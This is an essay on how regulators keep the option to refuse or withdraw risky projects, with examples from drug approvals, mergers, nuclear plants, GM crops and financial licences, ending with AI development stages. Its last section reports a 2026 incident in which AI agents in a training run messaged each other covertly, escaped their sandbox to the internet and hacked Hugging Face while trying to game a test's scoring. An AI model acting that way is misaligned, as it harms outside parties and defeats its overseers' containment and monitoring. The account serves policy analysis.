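Drug companies often miss the deadlines for trials required after early approval. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023), in *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*, examined 100 trials that companies had completed or should have completed by September 2021, and found that 54 were late. Half of the late trials had met the FDA's requirement by then, typically a year after the deadline. Another 24 were still unfinished and typically almost two years overdue. Of the 16 trials of non-cancer drugs, 15 were late.

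Beakes-Read and colleagues, who worked for the drug company Amgen, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They found 30 accelerated approvals that had been unresolved for more than 3.2 years at the end of 2021. They counted three as delinquent, five as dangling and 22 as on time, but 12 of those 22 were on time only because the FDA had agreed to new deadlines. Some of the extensions had good reasons, such as the Covid-19 pandemic. In four cancer trials, patients' disease had progressed more slowly than expected, which delayed the results but may have been good for the patients.

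Delays can be expensive even when they are justified. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), identified 35 approvals with trials that were past their original completion dates as of May 2022. Four had trials that were between five and almost twelve years late. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials. A company earns money from sales during a delay whether or not its drug works, so it may have little reason to hurry.

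Failed trials are rarer, but a failure doesn't always lead to withdrawal. Omae and colleagues found eight approvals outside cancer with a failed confirmatory trial. By January 2022, only one of those drugs had lost its approval because of the failure, more than 11 years after going on sale. Three others won full approval because different trials had succeeded, which is reasonable if those trials were sound.

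Withdrawals of cancer drugs have become more common and faster. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, counted 31 withdrawals, 24 of them in the previous five years. Twelve were for lack of benefit, nine because confirmatory data were missing, and ten over concerns about safety or effectiveness. Beakes-Read and colleagues report that the median time to withdrawal was about ten years for drugs approved before 2012 and 3.5 years for later ones. This exaggerates the improvement, because a drug approved in 2018 could be counted as withdrawn by 2021 only if the withdrawal was quick. Still, the FDA was clearly doing more. Companies gave up four dangling approvals in 2020 and 2021 after discussions with the agency, and four more later in 2021, after the FDA held public meetings on such cases in April.

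Doctors sometimes prescribe a drug less even before its approval is withdrawn. *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* covers 4,342 patients with cancers for which the FDA had approved drugs that later lost their approval. Before the negative trial results were published, 35.5% of new treatments used one of these drugs, compared with 15.7% between publication and withdrawal. Publishing a negative result may therefore protect many patients, though not all, before the regulator acts.

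### Three drugs that regulators tried to stop

Makena was an injection to prevent premature birth. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011 because a trial had shown fewer births before 37 weeks. The confirmatory trial, with 1,740 participants, tested whether the drug reduced even earlier births and serious illness in newborns. In March 2019 the company announced that the drug had reduced neither.

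The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020. The company asked for a hearing, as the law allowed, and argued that the women in the trial had a lower risk of premature birth than the American women who used the drug. At the hearing in October 2022, outside advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. The FDA withdrew the approval in April 2023, just over four years after the trial failed.

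Makena shows that withdrawing a drug can take years even when stopping it would cause little disruption. Each woman took it for only part of one pregnancy, so nobody depended on it long term, and the company could stop supplying it quickly. The FDA had the legal power to act, but after the drug failed its test, the agency took a year and a half to propose withdrawal and another two years to hold the hearing. Doctors could keep prescribing the drug during that time.

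Elevidys was a harder case. It is a single-infusion gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. The FDA granted accelerated approval in June 2023 for children aged four and five who could walk. The confirmatory trial missed its main goal that autumn. In June 2024 a senior official nevertheless overruled FDA reviewers, gave the drug full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and added accelerated approval for those who couldn't.

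In the first half of 2025, the manufacturer, Sarepta, reported that two teenagers who couldn't walk had died of liver failure after treatment. In June the company stopped shipments for such patients. In July it emerged that a patient in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy had also died of liver failure. On 18 July the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys, and Sarepta refused, saying it had seen no new danger for patients who could walk. Three days later it agreed to a pause.

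The FDA could have suspended the licence if it believed the drug endangered patients, but it would have had to defend that decision. A request was quicker, and the company complied once its refusal had become public. On 28 July the FDA said that shipments could resume for patients who could walk. In November it withdrew approval for patients who could not walk and added its strongest type of warning, for liver injury. These restrictions came after patients had died, and the infusion cannot be reversed in patients who have already received it.

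In Europe, a court briefly delayed the withdrawal of Ocaliva, a drug for the chronic liver disease primary biliary cholangitis. The EU authorised it conditionally in December 2016. The confirmatory trial found no difference between Ocaliva and a placebo in how many patients died, needed a liver transplant or suffered other serious complications. The EMA recommended revoking the authorisation in June 2024, and the Commission did so at the end of August.

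The company, Advanz Pharma, challenged the revocation in the EU's General Court, which temporarily suspended it within days. In late November the court refused to extend the suspension, so the revocation took effect again. The case delayed the regulators by about 12 weeks, a short time compared with the more than seven years the drug had been on sale when the EMA recommended revocation. In the United States, Ocaliva stayed on the market until September 2025, when the company that sold it there withdrew it at the FDA's request.

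Ocaliva's makers argued that the trial had failed partly because the drug was already on sale. Some patients in the placebo group left the trial or started taking the real drug, which could have hidden a benefit. The EMA considered this and still found the evidence insufficient. But selling a drug after early approval can damage the trial that is supposed to test it.

### Starting the trial before the sales

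Congress tried to fix this problem in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA). The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, or within a set time afterwards. It can also set conditions for the trial, including enrolment targets and a completion date (FDA Law Blog, *When Is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence*, 2025). Companies must report on progress about every six months, and the FDA can withdraw approval faster if they don't pursue the trial diligently.

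The faster procedure replaces the kind of formal hearing that delayed the Makena decision. The FDA has to explain why it wants to withdraw the drug, offer the company a meeting and a written appeal, and invite public comments. The company can ask for outside advisers to meet, but only if they haven't already considered the matter.

Trials that start before approval finish sooner. In the study by Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, drugs with a trial already under way took a median of 2.8 years to reach full approval, compared with 5.6 years for the rest. The gap was about the same when the researchers included withdrawn drugs. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues found that withdrawals took a median of 3.8 years if the trial had begun before approval and 7.3 years if it had not.

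Part of this difference arises simply because a trial that began a year before approval has a year less to run afterwards. Companies may also start trials earlier for drugs they expect to succeed, so forcing a reluctant company to start early might not save as much time. But an early start is still valuable, because it shortens the period in which patients take an unproven drug. Patients are also easier to recruit before approval, because once a drug is on sale, many won't join a trial in which they might get a placebo.

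In its January 2025 draft guidance, the FDA said it generally intends to require a trial to be under way. That means the company has begun enrolling patients, has a reasonable completion date and has made enough progress to suggest it will meet that date. Where recruitment after approval would be especially hard, the agency may require full enrolment first. It may make exceptions for some rare diseases, or for drugs that can be tested only during an outbreak that hasn't happened yet.

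The FDA was already using this approach before it published the draft. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* reports that Richard Pazdur, then the agency's head of cancer drugs, said he would refuse accelerated approval without a trial under way, even for a product that seemed safe and effective. In March 2024 the agency turned down odronextamab, a blood cancer drug made by Regeneron. The company said the only obstacle was that too few patients had enrolled in the confirmatory trials. The EU authorised the drug that August. American patients may have lost months of access to a useful treatment, but refusing the drug then cost the company much less than a later withdrawal would have.

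The FDA first used the faster withdrawal procedure in February 2024 against Pepaxto, a myeloma drug whose confirmatory trial had suggested that patients taking it might die sooner. The decision came about seven months after the agency formally proposed withdrawal, much faster than the two and a half years for Makena. But the company had stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States in 2021, so hardly anyone stood to lose from the decision. Withdrawing a popular drug that was bringing in billions of dollars would be a fairer test of the procedure.

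The reform also doesn't settle which drugs should get early approval. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, a 2025 review of 24 drugs, found problems with three that the FDA had approved despite concerns from its own reviewers, outside advisers or both. Two were off the market by then, and the third drug's confirmatory trial was late. The inspector general recommended that the FDA define when its internal council on accelerated approval must advise on a drug. The agency disagreed, and the inspector general closed the recommendation in May 2026 without any change.

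### When is stopping sales enough?

Medicines come closer than reactors or pipelines to the conditions under which economic theory favours approving first and withdrawing later. No one has to build infrastructure that serves only one drug's patients, and a regulator can stop new prescriptions without cutting off a region's electricity. For most drugs, harm also stops building up when patients stop taking them. Withdrawal need not be permanent. Belantamab mafodotin returned to the European market in 2025, in combination with other drugs, after new trials succeeded.

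These advantages are weakest where patients have no good alternative. People with a fatal disease may reasonably prefer an uncertain drug to nothing, and they and their families may fight to keep it. Regulators should listen to their experience, but it can't show whether they would have done as well without the drug. A regulator that withdraws the drug has to face these patients and families in person, but it can't easily identify the patients who would avoid side effects or find a better treatment as a result.

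Stopping sales of a gene therapy such as Elevidys protects only future patients. Patients who have had the infusion cannot undo it or simply switch to another drug, and the antibodies it produces may prevent them from receiving a better gene therapy later. The regulator would do better to limit how many patients receive such a treatment until the confirmatory trial has results, even though some who might benefit would have to wait.

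## Which interim restrictions keep refusal possible?

An interim restriction limits what a company may do while a condition is still unchecked. For example, a regulator can limit how many patients receive a gene therapy while its trial continues. It can also make a company wait before starting, stop it between stages, or give it a permission that expires. Or it can let the work go ahead but require that it can be undone at a reasonable cost. All of these restrictions take time or money even when the project turns out to be fine, and each works against only some kinds of irreversibility.

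### Waiting before the start

In 1957 El Paso Natural Gas bought Pacific Northwest Pipeline, which, according to Time magazine, brought gas to 11 million consumers in six western states. Pacific Northwest had wanted to sell gas in California, where El Paso was the only supplier, and the US Justice Department sued to undo the purchase. Baer (1996), then head of the competition bureau at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), recounted that the government took seven years to win in the Supreme Court, which ordered El Paso to sell the company "without delay", and that the sale took another ten years. By one estimate, El Paso made $10 million from the acquisition for each year it kept the company.

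A company in El Paso's position gains from every delay. Meanwhile it moves staff, replaces equipment and combines the two businesses, until there may be no separate company left to sell. *The Effectiveness of Relief Decrees in Antimerger Cases* (Elzinga, 1967) examined 39 American merger cases that the government had won or settled, and rated each remedy by whether the business that the buyer had to give up was independent and able to survive. It rated ten remedies successful or sufficient, eight deficient and 21 unsuccessful. When it also counted how long the remedy had taken, more than three-quarters were unsuccessful.

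According to Baer, Elzinga's *The Antimerger Law* (1969) found that 90% of the merger remedies it examined were unsuccessful or deficient. In three of the four cases that did better, the government had stopped the merger before the companies completed it. These are one economist's ratings of a small sample, but they suggest that the government needed to act before the merger.

The government had to know about a merger in time to ask for a preliminary injunction. From 1967 the FTC required some companies to report planned mergers 60 days ahead, but according to its history of the subject, it could not make them wait. Between 1956 and 1971 the government challenged 167 mergers and asked for a preliminary injunction in only 50. Baer inferred that the government had found out about most of the others too late, though it may sometimes have had other reasons for not asking.

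Congress added the missing waiting period in the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days. If officials ask for more information, the companies can't complete the deal until they have supplied it and a further waiting period has passed. So companies now want to answer quickly, whereas El Paso benefited from delay.

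Baer illustrates the new law with another gas pipeline case. In 1995 Questar, the only company transporting gas to Salt Lake City, planned to buy half of Kern River, its only possible competitor there. The FTC found that Questar was already cutting prices for some large customers to stop them switching. It decided to seek an injunction, and the companies dropped the deal. The whole process took months, and Kern River went back to looking for customers.

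Baer was praising his own agency's programme, but later evidence on remedies is also more encouraging than Elzinga's. Davidson and Licker (1999), two FTC staff members, interviewed people involved in sales the agency had ordered. An FTC official reported the following year that most of these sales had created a viable competitor. By then the agency usually settled the terms of a sale before the merger went through. Davidson and Licker's methods differed from Elzinga's, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The official also warned that a buyer may fail to replace the lost competitor even if it invests heavily and wants to succeed.

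A waiting period works only if the harm is visible before it ends. Officials can still challenge a merger years later, as the FTC did in December 2020 when it sued to undo Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, but by then they face the problem of separating the businesses. The law also delays many harmless deals. Companies reported 3,087 transactions in the 1996 fiscal year, and the government challenged only a small fraction of them.

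British planning conditions can forbid any work until the council has agreed something important. Work done in breach of such a condition generally doesn't count as starting the development, so the permission can expire as if the developer had done nothing. A 1974 permission for flats in Torbay, Devon, barred work until the council had agreed the ground-floor levels. The developer did some work on the access without that agreement, and in *Greyfort Properties v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* (2011), the Court of Appeal held that the permission had lapsed.

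*Hart Aggregates v Hartlepool Borough Council* (2005) had the opposite result. A 1971 quarry permission required a restoration scheme, agreed with the council, before extraction began. The company extracted stone without one, and decades later the council argued that the permission was no longer valid. The judge disagreed because the condition did not expressly forbid quarrying and concerned only restoration, which he did not consider central to the permission. The results therefore differed because of the wording and importance of the conditions, not because of how much work each developer had done. The case also shows that a condition meant to be met before work starts can be put off until later if nobody checks it at the start.

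In the United States, the White House Council on Environmental Quality used to have a general rule for projects under federal environmental review. Until the agency reviewing a project had made its decision, the rule barred any action on the project that would harm the environment or limit the choice of reasonable alternatives. The second restriction matters because a developer can narrow the options without touching the place that needs protection.

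A Maryland county tried something like this in the 1980s, when it planned to build a highway on either side of a state park before getting the federal approval it needed to cross the park. In *Maryland Conservation Council v. Gilchrist* (1986), a federal appeals court held that a judge could stop the county from building those sections first. The court reasoned that they would point at the park "like gun barrels" and make it hard for federal officials to choose another route. The ruling protected the officials' freedom to refuse, but they didn't use it, and the highway eventually went through the park.

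The Council withdrew its regulations in April 2025. Federal law still requires environmental reviews, but agencies now follow their own procedures, so the limits on early work differ by agency. The NRC's rule for plants that make or enrich nuclear fuel appears in *§ 70.23 Requirements for the approval of applications* in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations. Under this rule, starting construction before the NRC has reached its environmental conclusion is "grounds for denial" of the licence.

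That doesn't oblige the NRC to refuse, even though it sounds severe. If a company built most of a useful plant too early, the NRC would have to decide whether to waste it, and the finished work would again favor approval. An injunction during the first week of work is easier to carry out than a refusal at the end.

The effect of a construction ban also depends on what counts as construction. For reactors, eCFR's *§ 50.10 License required; limited work authorization* lets a company clear the site, dig the excavation and put up offices and warehouses before it has permission to build. The company can also order major components, as long as they are made away from their final position. This is reasonable because none of it creates a nuclear hazard and some components take years to make. But it also lets a company spend a great deal of money before construction legally begins.

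### Stopping between stages

Hold points are used for projects that have to start before all the evidence is in. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British nuclear sites, uses two kinds, and its *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) explains the difference.

Binding hold points rest on powers written into every site licence. ONR can tell the company not to go beyond a certain stage without ONR's formal consent, and a company that goes ahead anyway commits an offence. Administrative hold points rest on the company's own procedures, in which it promises to wait for ONR's agreement. They have no basis in statute. ONR likes them because the binding powers can be inflexible, whereas it can release a minor administrative hold point by email or in meeting minutes. If the company ignores an administrative hold point, ONR can fall back on its binding powers.

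A hold point just before fuel arrives can stop a reactor before it exposes anyone to radiation. ONR may also control construction well before that, partly to prevent "the foreclosure of options". British operators must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so the cost of a safety measure affects whether they have to take it. Once the walls are built, a company can say that a repair costs more than it saves, as in the plant example, where the cost of the repair rose from 1 to 4.

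ONR calls this reasoning a "negative" or "reverse" risk argument. British regulators expect companies to spend somewhat more on safety than a simple balance of costs and benefits would require, so the company might lose the argument over this repair. But if the late repair cost 40 instead of 4, the company would very probably win. A hold point before the walls go up lets ONR judge the design while the repair still costs 1.

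At Hinkley Point C in Somerset, ONR gave EDF consent in March 2017 to pour concrete for a network of underground galleries. EDF couldn't treat this as permission for the reactor, because it needed another consent for the concrete base of the first reactor. ONR gave that consent in November 2018. Since the project passed both hold points, the case doesn't show what ONR would do with a bad design.

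A hold point can fail if it comes before any radiological hazard but after a design has become expensive to change. *LC20* (2021), ONR's guide to inspecting design changes during construction, accepts that a company may adopt a change before it has the full safety justification. The company has to list what is missing and supply all of it before there is any radiological hazard. ONR can still keep the fuel out at that point, but the company may already have built the change into the plant, and removing it would cost far more than rejecting a drawing. ONR needs to watch for changes that would be hard to remove and stop them earlier.

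A company can also divide one large change into several small ones, each too minor to need ONR's attention. The guide tells inspectors to look for procedures that group related changes.

Schedules put a subtler pressure on ONR to approve. ONR typically advises companies to allow three months for a decision and expects them to plan so that the rest of the project isn't waiting for it, which makes hold points much less disruptive. But if a company submits its evidence late, thousands of workers may be waiting, and each week of further questions becomes expensive. Companies should have to submit early enough that ONR can refuse without stopping the whole site.

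The evidence required at a hold point matters as much as the hold point's date. At Flamanville, a hold point before the vessel went into the building would have caught the carbon problem only if the regulator had first required the tests that Areva ran months later. The FDA now sets a similar requirement for medicines when it refuses early approval until the confirmatory trial is enrolling patients.

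### Limiting how much and for how long

When a regulator can learn only from real use, it can allow a small amount of use. Reactor operators raise power in steps for this reason, and developers could release AI models to a few users first. The American dispute over genetically modified crops shows how much the result depends on exactly what the regulator restricts.

In 2005 the US Department of Agriculture allowed farmers to grow alfalfa that Monsanto had modified to survive the weedkiller Roundup, without first preparing a full environmental impact statement. Geertson Seed Farms, which grew ordinary alfalfa seed, and others sued because bees could carry pollen from the modified plants into neighbouring fields. More than 3,000 farmers had planted about 220,000 acres by the time a federal judge ruled in 2007 that the department should have done the full study.

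The judge cancelled the approval and stopped nearly all new planting, but let farmers keep what they had already planted. He also barred the department from allowing even limited planting until the study was done. In *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that he had gone too far. The department might, for example, allow the crop only in places far from any ordinary alfalfa, under rules that made pollen very unlikely to spread. If it did, the growers could challenge that decision.

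The Supreme Court left the cancellation in place, so farmers still couldn't plant the modified alfalfa seed freely. The department had won the option of a partial release in court but never used it. The department finished its study, considered keeping some geographical limits, and lifted all restrictions in January 2011.

The US Department of Agriculture used partial release for genetically modified sugar beet. In 2009 a federal judge found that the department had approved the beet without a proper environmental study. He cancelled the approval in August 2010, when about 95% of the American crop was modified, but exempted beets already in the ground. In February 2011 the department let farmers continue growing modified beet for sugar under conditions, with tighter control over beet grown for seed. It lifted the remaining restrictions in July 2012, after completing the study.

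Farmers normally harvest sugar beet in its first year, before it flowers, so fields grown for sugar release very little pollen, while seed crops have to flower. By treating the two differently, the department's conditions could limit the spread of the modified genes without stopping sugar production.

But the conditions did nothing about dependence. Nearly all growers had switched to the new beet, and there was not enough ordinary seed for them to switch back quickly. If the study had revealed a serious problem, a ban would have removed a large part of the country's sugar supply. A limit on the new beet's share of the crop in 2005 would have done more to keep refusal practical than rules about flowering in 2011. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend this sort of cap, although it would have imposed a cost in the meantime on farmers who found the new beet cheaper to grow.

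A regulator can limit how long an interim approval lasts as well as how much it allows. Britain plans to do both for new financial firms, some of which can't yet meet all the standards for authorisation. HM Treasury's *Creating a Provisional Licences Authorisation Regime* (2025) describes a licence that would last up to 18 months. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) would limit how much business the firm could do, and might bar contracts that run past the end of the licence. The firm would have to show at the outset that it could close down in an orderly way. If it did not win full authorisation in time, its permission would end and it would have to stop the licensed business.

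This reverses the usual default, because the licence would end unless the FCA chose to authorise the firm. The FCA wouldn't need to prove that the firm was dangerous or overcome its reluctance to act. The limits on business would also help by keeping the number of customers small.

Ministers do not yet have the power they need. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Delivering The Leeds Reforms (And More)* (2026) reported that the bill containing it entered Parliament in May 2026, and the page for UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) showed the bill still in the House of Commons in late November.

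Britain already has a similar system for new banks, called mobilisation, which lets a bank start with a strict limit on deposits while it raises money and builds its systems. Monzo received a restricted licence in August 2016 and had the restrictions lifted the following April. Bank North, in Manchester, received one in 2021 but failed to raise enough capital and began closing down in 2022. Its closure caused less disruption than closing a bank with millions of customers would have.

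Expiry dates don't work if the regulator keeps extending them. Mississippi's regulator treated a 12-month limit as a reason for letting xAI's turbines run without permits, and then let some of them stay longer. The Treasury proposes allowing an extension only if the firm applied for full authorisation in good time and cooperated, and the FCA still hasn't decided on the application. That seems fair to the firm, but it weakens the deadline when the FCA is slow.

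An 18-month licence also cannot reveal harms that take longer to appear. The Treasury says pension advice may be unsuitable for this reason. A customer could follow bad advice during the provisional period and discover the loss at retirement, long after the FCA had fully authorised the firm based on its clean record.

### Making it cheaper to turn back

Sometimes a regulator lets work begin but makes the company prepare to undo it. The NRC can issue a limited work authorisation, which allows a reactor company to drive piles and lay foundations before it has permission to build the rest. The company must first submit a plan for undoing the work. If the NRC later refuses the main application, or the company gives up, the company must begin carrying out the plan within a reasonable time and finish within 18 months.

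Southern Nuclear received such an authorisation for Vogtle in August 2009 and later won the full licence, so it never had to undo the work. An older project, the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee, came closer to testing whether such work could be undone. Congress stopped funding it in 1983, after crews had prepared the site and begun digging. The Department of Energy then stabilised the ground and filled in part of the excavation. The job was mostly earthmoving because nobody had poured concrete for a reactor building or brought in fuel.

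Under the rules, early work is also entirely at the company's risk, and the NRC will not consider sunk costs when it decides on the main application. As in the PRDC case, ignoring the money already spent doesn't remove the advantage of a reactor with finished foundations, which costs less to complete. Limiting the authorisation to piles and foundations probably protects the NRC's freedom to refuse better than any rule about sunk costs, because it leaves most of the money unspent.

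When companies have merged or are about to, competition authorities can issue a hold-separate order, which requires the buyer to run the acquired business separately, usually with its own managers, until the authority has decided on the merger. This keeps the business intact so that the authority can still order its sale.

In August 2021 the gene-sequencing company Illumina bought Grail, which was developing a blood test for cancer, while the European Commission was still reviewing the deal. The Commission ordered Illumina to keep Grail separate, deal with it at arm's length and continue to fund it. In October 2023 it told Illumina to undo the purchase, which American authorities had also fought. Grail became an independent company again in June 2024, less than three years after the purchase, whereas El Paso took 17 years to give up its pipeline company.

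In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had never had the legal power to review Illumina's merger. The order to keep the companies apart had therefore kept the merger practical to undo, although the Commission had no right to undo it. Meanwhile, Illumina had paid to run a business it couldn't use as it wished.

Hold-separate orders also have ordinary weaknesses. The buyer has little reason to look after a business it may lose, and good staff may leave while its future is uncertain. If the business is badly damaged by the time the order ends, little of the earlier competition has been preserved. An independent monitor has to check for shared information and neglected investment, perhaps for years.

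A bond is money that a company sets aside, or gets a bank or insurer to guarantee, in case it fails to meet an obligation. Mining companies often have to provide one before they start digging, so that the authorities can pay to restore the land if the companies don't. Bonds do less to keep refusal possible than they appear to, though they are attractive because they cause little delay and seem to make refusal affordable.

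Suppose the company in the earlier example, whose plant has a harm of 8, must post a bond of 5, which it loses to the public if the regulator closes the plant. Closure would then cost the company 18 instead of 13, so it would build only if the chance of closure was below 10%, compared with about 13% without the bond. The bond gives a company that suspects its plant is dangerous more reason to design a safer one or not build at all.

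If the company builds anyway, closing the plant still costs society 7, because somebody has to dismantle it and its output is lost. The bond transfers 5 from the company to the public, which leaves the total unchanged. In the battery example, the carmakers would have nowhere to send their old batteries, however large the company's bond.

Bonds do help when the company might go bankrupt. Without one, taxpayers could have to pay the 3 for dismantling, and a regulator worried about the public budget might keep the plant open to avoid the bill. A bond of 3 removes that worry. A larger one could also compensate the workers, which might make closure easier to defend in the town. Both bonds affect who pays, which may make the regulator more willing to close the plant, but neither makes the plant less useful to the people who depend on it.

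Even this limited protection requires a bond large enough to cover restoration. When Scottish Coal collapsed in 2013, East Ayrshire Council found that the bonds for its opencast mines covered only a fraction of the estimated restoration cost, and it could not get more from a bankrupt company. A regulator should recalculate the bond as the mine gets deeper, and stop the digging if the company won't increase the bond.

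### Hearing about a project early

None of these restrictions works if the regulator learns about a project too late. Nuclear inspectors had this problem with new plants in countries that had promised not to make nuclear weapons. The IAEA checks such promises under agreements with each country, and a provision called Code 3.1 sets out when a country must give the agency the design of a new facility.

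Under the original Code 3.1, a country normally had to give the IAEA design information for a new nuclear facility no later than 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. By then the building could be almost complete. In the early 1990s, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the IAEA's board asked countries to accept a modified Code 3.1. They now have to provide preliminary design information as soon as they decide to build.

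This gives inspectors time to plan where cameras and seals will go, and to see pipes and rooms before concrete hides them. It also means that a country with a secret building site is already in breach when the site is discovered, whereas the old rule let a country dig an enrichment plant into a mountain and say nothing for years without violating its obligations.

Iran accepted the modified rule in 2003, but in March 2007 it said it was going back to the old one. The IAEA replied that neither side could change the arrangement alone. In September 2009 Iran told the agency that it was building a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, near Qom. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced the plant's existence a few days later. Iran maintained that it had given notice well before the old rule required. The IAEA held that Iran should have reported the plant when it decided to build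 it.

Iran agreed to apply the modified rule again under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped applying it in February 2021. The dispute was unresolved when the United States bombed Fordow in June 2025.

The agency seems to have had the better legal argument, since an agreement that either side can rewrite alone would be worth little. But that did not get inspectors into Fordow any earlier. A country that wants to hide a plant won't report its decision to build it, and only that country knows for certain when it made the decision. The IAEA also has no power to forbid construction. As the FTC found with its merger reports in the 1960s, early notice gives an authority time, but the authority needs some other way to make the other side wait.

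### Choosing a restriction

Interim restrictions delay good projects as well as bad ones, so it makes sense to hold back only the step that would be hard to reverse. For a genetically modified crop, that step may be flowering, and for a merger, it may be combining the two companies' staff.

| Restriction | Kind of irreversibility it addresses | Cost in delay |
|---|---|---|
| Merger waiting period | Two businesses combining their staff, equipment and customers | Usually about a month; longer if officials investigate |
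| Planning condition that forbids work | Construction and changes to the land | Until the council agrees the missing details |
| Limit on work during environmental review | Damage to the site, and spending that favours one option | Up to the length of the review, which can be years |
| Hold point | Finished work that makes a safer design too expensive or hides a fault | Typically three months for a British nuclear decision, less if other work can continue |
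| Partial release | Spread of an organism; dependence, if the limit also covers total use | Slower adoption until the evidence arrives |
| Expiring licence | Customers coming to depend on a firm | Up to 18 months of limited business under the British plan |
| Limited work authorisation with a plan to undo the work | Physical changes to the site | Little, since some work starts before the main permission |
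| Hold-separate order | Two businesses combining after a purchase | The purchase can go ahead, but its benefits may wait for years |
| Bond | Clean-up costs that a bankrupt company would leave to the public | Little, apart from the time needed to arrange the money |
| Early design notice | None directly; it gives others time to act before construction | Little or none, unless someone objects |

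## At what stage does an AI model become hard to withdraw?

Publishing an AI model's weights is the hardest step to reverse. Until then the developer holds every copy, unless someone has stolen one, and can switch the model off without leaving a physical hazard such as a radioactive building. But a model can do harm long before its weights are published, and in 2026 some did so before their developers had released them to anyone.

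Developers train a frontier model in a data centre full of specialised chips. In the main training run, the model learns to predict text and other data. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Developers test the model during and after training. Their own staff then use it, followed by selected customers and finally the public. The public usually reaches the model over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's computers, but some developers also publish the weights.

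| Stage | What the developer has committed | Harm already possible | Who can still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre and chips | Often billions of dollars, mostly on equipment that other models can use | Pollution; strain on the local grid | Planning, power and environmental authorities; investors; suppliers |
| Main training run | Weeks or months of computing time | Theft of a partly trained model | The developer, or whoever runs the data centre |
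| Reinforcement learning | More computing time | Break-ins by a model that can use tools | The developer, if it notices |
| Testing | Comparatively little | Break-ins, sometimes with safeguards switched off | The developer, if it notices |
| Internal deployment | Its own working routines | Faults or sabotage in the company's software | The developer |
| Limited access | Contracts with a few customers | Misuse by those customers, or by someone who takes over their accounts | The developer, one customer at a time |
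| Public hosted access | Revenue and reputation | Misuse by anyone who gets past the safeguards | The developer, for everyone at once |
| Open weights | Control of the model | Misuse with the safeguards removed | Nobody, for copies already downloaded |

A government may be able to order a developer to stop at several of these stages, depending on the law.

### Spending before there is a model

xAI planned to spend $20 billion on its data centre in Southaven. If a data centre like that lasted five years, each day would use up about $11 million of its cost, whether or not the chips were working. A developer therefore has a strong reason to keep them busy, but it can do so with a different model.

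This makes a finished model cheaper to refuse than the plant in the earlier example, where closure lost the full 12 the plant would have brought in. Suppose a new model would also bring in 12, but an older model running on the same chips would bring in 9. Holding back the new model costs 3. If customers leave for a competitor in the meantime, so that the older model would bring in only 5, the cost rises to 7.

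During the main training run, the chief danger is that someone copies the model. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argues in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that checks before release come too late to prevent this, because by then a dangerous model already exists inside the company and a thief could take it. It wants governments to decide in advance which systems are too risky to build. That would deal with theft, but regulators would have to rely on forecasts because they can't test a model before it exists.

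### The attack on Hugging Face

Reinforcement learning creates a more direct danger, because developers let the model run programs and use other tools. A running copy that uses tools to work through a task is called an agent. Developers try to confine agents to sandboxes, which are isolated computers with little or no internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that the model may not have finished its safety training at this stage.

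In May 2026, agents in an OpenAI training run began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. On 26 May one of them reached the internet. An internal team noticed both problems around then, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But when the agents' heavy use broke the service in early July, the managers handling the breakdown didn't know about the messages. Staff repaired the service, which happened to delete the messages, and restarted the company's cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and get online.

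In the tests, agents had to break into software inside the sandbox. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model OpenAI had tried, and some were probably impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 11 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

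At OpenAI's invitation, two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated an attack by AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. They already had answers that would have passed, but wrongly believed the scoring system would also check how they had found them. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

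Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Unusual activity inside OpenAI triggered that company's own security alert on 19 July, eight days after the break-in. OpenAI linked this activity to the attack the next day and admitted responsibility on 21 July. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

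Most of the attack came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a law that required a check only before release would have missed it. OpenAI could easily withdraw the model by stopping the tests and locking away the weights. But some of the harm was already done, because agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had copied private data from Hugging Face into a public collection, where anyone could have downloaded it.

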